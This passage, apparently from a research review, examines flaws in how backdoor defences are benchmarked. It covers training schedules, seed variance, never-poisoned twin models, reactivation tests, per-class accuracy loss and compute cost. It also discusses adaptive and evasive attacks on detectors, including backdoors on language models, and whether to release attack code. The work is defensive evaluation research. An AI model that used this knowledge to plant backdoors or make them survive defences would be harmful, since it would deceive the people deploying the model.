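Using BackdoorBench's training schedule was enough to make both defences work in the other set-up, but changing only the learning rate was not. The last two rows come from only three models each, and Xu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The 100-epoch schedule may have produced a weaker backdoor, since the ASR before the defence was 90%, compared with about 95% after 40 epochs. Whatever the reason, a benchmark that trains each attack in only one way could pass or fail a defence because of how the attack was trained.

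Sometimes an attack fails even before any defence is applied. Xu and colleagues ran BackdoorBench's WaNet attack with 11 random seeds, and three of them gave an ASR of only 37%, 64% and 75%. An evaluator who trained a single model would have had about a one in four chance of getting one of these. Part of the cause was the learning-rate schedule that the benchmark uses for WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP. The first reduction is set for epoch 100, when training ends, so it never takes effect. With a corrected schedule, WaNet worked with all 11 seeds.

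A defence's results can also vary between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half.

An average over runs can hide occasional failures. Suppose one defence leaves an ASR of 10% in all ten runs, while another leaves 1% in nine runs and 91% in the tenth. Both average 10%, but the second defence failed in one run. A benchmark should report the result of each run, or at least the number of failures, and confirm before each run that the backdoor works.

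### Never-poisoned twins and reactivation

TARE's main proposal is to train a twin for each backdoored model, with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, and apply the same defence to both. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins' training data usually includes ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. For Blended, ten images gave an ASR between 11% and 16%, so they reduced the number to one.

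The twins show that much of the clean accuracy lost to a defence may have nothing to do with removing a backdoor. On the BadNets twins, ordinary fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 0.13 points and I-BAU lowered it by 5.7. SAU lowered it by 2.7 points on the twins, compared with 1.4 points on the backdoored models.

Twins can also reveal a misleading gain in accuracy. Fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of BackdoorBench's WaNet models by 3.1 points, but it also raised the twins' accuracy by 2.0 points, because the faulty learning-rate schedule had left both sets of models undertrained. With the schedule corrected, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD lowered the twins' accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. BackdoorBench's rating hides this problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy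 loss depended on these undertrained models.

Xu and colleagues used twins to measure accuracy, but the same models could provide the controls that many reactivation experiments lack. Let θ_b be the backdoored model, θ_c its twin, D the defence, and T a test such as brief retraining on poisoned images or a search for an altered trigger. The useful quantity is

excess ASR = ASR(T(D(θ_b))) − ASR(T(D(θ_c)))

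When T is a search for an altered trigger, ASR is the success rate of the trigger it finds. If the search succeeds on 90% of images in the defended model and 85% in the defended twin, only the five-point excess counts as evidence of the old backdoor. If T is instead brief retraining and the success rates are 90% and 5%, the excess is 85 points. Both models have gone through the defence, so its general effects should largely cancel out.

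Both tests belong in a benchmark because they have different weaknesses. An evaluator should publish both success rates as well as the difference, so that readers can see when the twin's rate is so high that the difference can only be small.

### Harder datasets and other architectures

On ImageNet-1K, Abad and colleagues found that only Metasift stopped the attacks and kept the model useful, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and a clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%, depending on the architecture. The other defences either left the backdoor working or made the model useless. NAD, which had been among the best on MNIST and CIFAR-100, reduced clean accuracy to almost zero.

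Metasift would have looked unpromising on the easier data. With 5% of CIFAR-100 poisoned, it left an average ASR of 47.5% and a clean accuracy of only 12.2%. It also doesn't help someone who has bought a trained model, because it works on the data before training.

Default settings may explain some of the failures on ImageNet-1K. The runs without poison partly show where the damage comes from. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU left clean accuracy between 38% and 40% at every poisoning rate, including zero, so the defence itself caused the damage.

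FT-SAM's results also varied with the dataset. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested eight of the existing attacks on both CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. After FT-SAM, the attacks' mean ASR was 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 32.9% on the ImageNet subset, where the highest was 98.9%. The researchers had shortened FT-SAM's training on the larger images to preserve accuracy, so the dataset alone may not explain the difference. But a defender with large images would face the same trade-off.

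Changing the architecture can have a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace left an average ASR of about 7% in a DenseNet-121 and 51% in a vision transformer. A benchmark therefore needs at least one large dataset and one transformer. It also needs separate tests for language models, since TrojAI's final report describes detection methods that often failed when researchers moved them from images to text.

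### Accuracy in each class

Overall clean accuracy can hide serious damage to a single class. If one of C equally common classes loses δ points and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C. Gains in other classes can offset this drop.

Song and colleagues (September 2026) looked for such losses in models that had already passed the usual tests. For each defence, they kept the versions with an ASR of at most 10%, chose the one with the highest clean accuracy, and then examined its accuracy on each class. On CIFAR-100 models with a BadNets backdoor, ANP reduced overall accuracy by 1.9 points but reduced accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52 points. Because there are 100 classes, that loss accounts for only about half a point of the overall drop.

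Song and colleagues recommend reporting the greatest loss in any class and the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of classes. Checking only the target class is not enough, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defence, it was never the class with the greatest loss. A defender also would not know which class was the target.

Small losses in the worst class may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. Suppose a defence changes the result on 20 of them, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The standard deviation of the class's accuracy change is then about 4.5 points, and the largest loss among 100 such classes would typically be around 11 points. A loss of 52 points is far too large to be chance, but a loss of ten could be. Repeating the measurement on a never-poisoned twin would show whether the defence damages the same class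 when there is no backdoor.

### The cost of a full test

These requirements multiply the computing needed. BackdoorBench's 12 attacks, 16 defences, four datasets and four architectures give 3,072 combinations at a single poisoning rate. Repeating each combination five times, with a twin for each run, would bring the total to 30,720 runs. Runs in the experiments by Abad and colleagues took about an hour and a half on average. At that rate, the benchmark would take more than five years of computing time, not counting adaptive attacks.

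Scoring defences by their worst case can reduce the amount of testing. An evaluator can begin with a few strong attacks and stop as soon as a defence clearly fails, because further attacks cannot improve its worst-case score. Only the defences that pass would need the larger datasets, the reactivation tests and a specially designed attack. The table of results would be incomplete, but a defender choosing a method does not need to know exactly how badly the rejected ones perform.

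The benchmark should also report how much time and memory each defence needs. Several of the methods that Abad and colleagues tried did not finish within ten hours, and some ImageNet-1K runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. A useful baseline is the time and memory needed to train a new model on the available clean data. If a defence needs more than that and produces a less accurate model, the defender would do better to train the new model.

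### Objections to a standard benchmark

Adaptive attacks are difficult to standardise. An attack designed for FT-SAM may be useless against ANP, so two defences would face different tests. A failed attack might also mean that the attacker lacked skill or time. This is a particular concern when defence designers build the adaptive attack themselves, because they have little incentive to break their own work.

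A benchmark can standardise the rules instead of the attack. The evasive track of the *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) did this for detection. According to the competition's website, participants received clean networks and a list of attack specifications, and trained backdoored networks to evade detection. The server checked that these networks met the specifications, then tested whether a detector could distinguish them from clean networks that participants had not seen.

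The same approach could work for purification. Participants would submit models that meet minimum levels of clean accuracy and ASR, and the organisers would apply the defence and run the reactivation tests. Scores would still depend on how much effort participants put into attacking each defence, so the organisers should publish the number of attempts and the computing budget, and treat the highest ASR as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

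A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date, and defence designers may learn to defeat those attacks in particular. But replacing the set every year would make old and new results hard to compare. A benchmark could keep a permanent core, add new attacks in numbered versions, and rerun earlier defences each time. With worst-case scoring, adding attacks could only worsen a defence's result on the same models or leave it unchanged, whereas with a mean score, adding weak attacks could improve it. Rerunning defences requires their code, which about 80% of the papers in the review by Abad and colleagues provide.

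The most serious objection is that publishing strong attacks could help malicious suppliers. Secrecy offers limited protection, since suppliers can already test a model against published defences and keep adjusting it until the backdoor survives. But a working attack program would reduce the time and expertise they need. Releasing a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, which few people would deploy, is less risky than releasing a tool that works on popular language models.

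As a compromise based on TrojAI's hidden testing, organisers could publish an attack's objective and results but keep the most dangerous code and models on their own servers, where researchers could submit defences for testing. Outsiders would then have to trust tests they could not fully reproduce. Openness seems worth the risk for small image classifiers, where errors like BackdoorBench's learning-rate schedule were found because the settings were public. The case for restricting access is stronger for attacks on widely used models.
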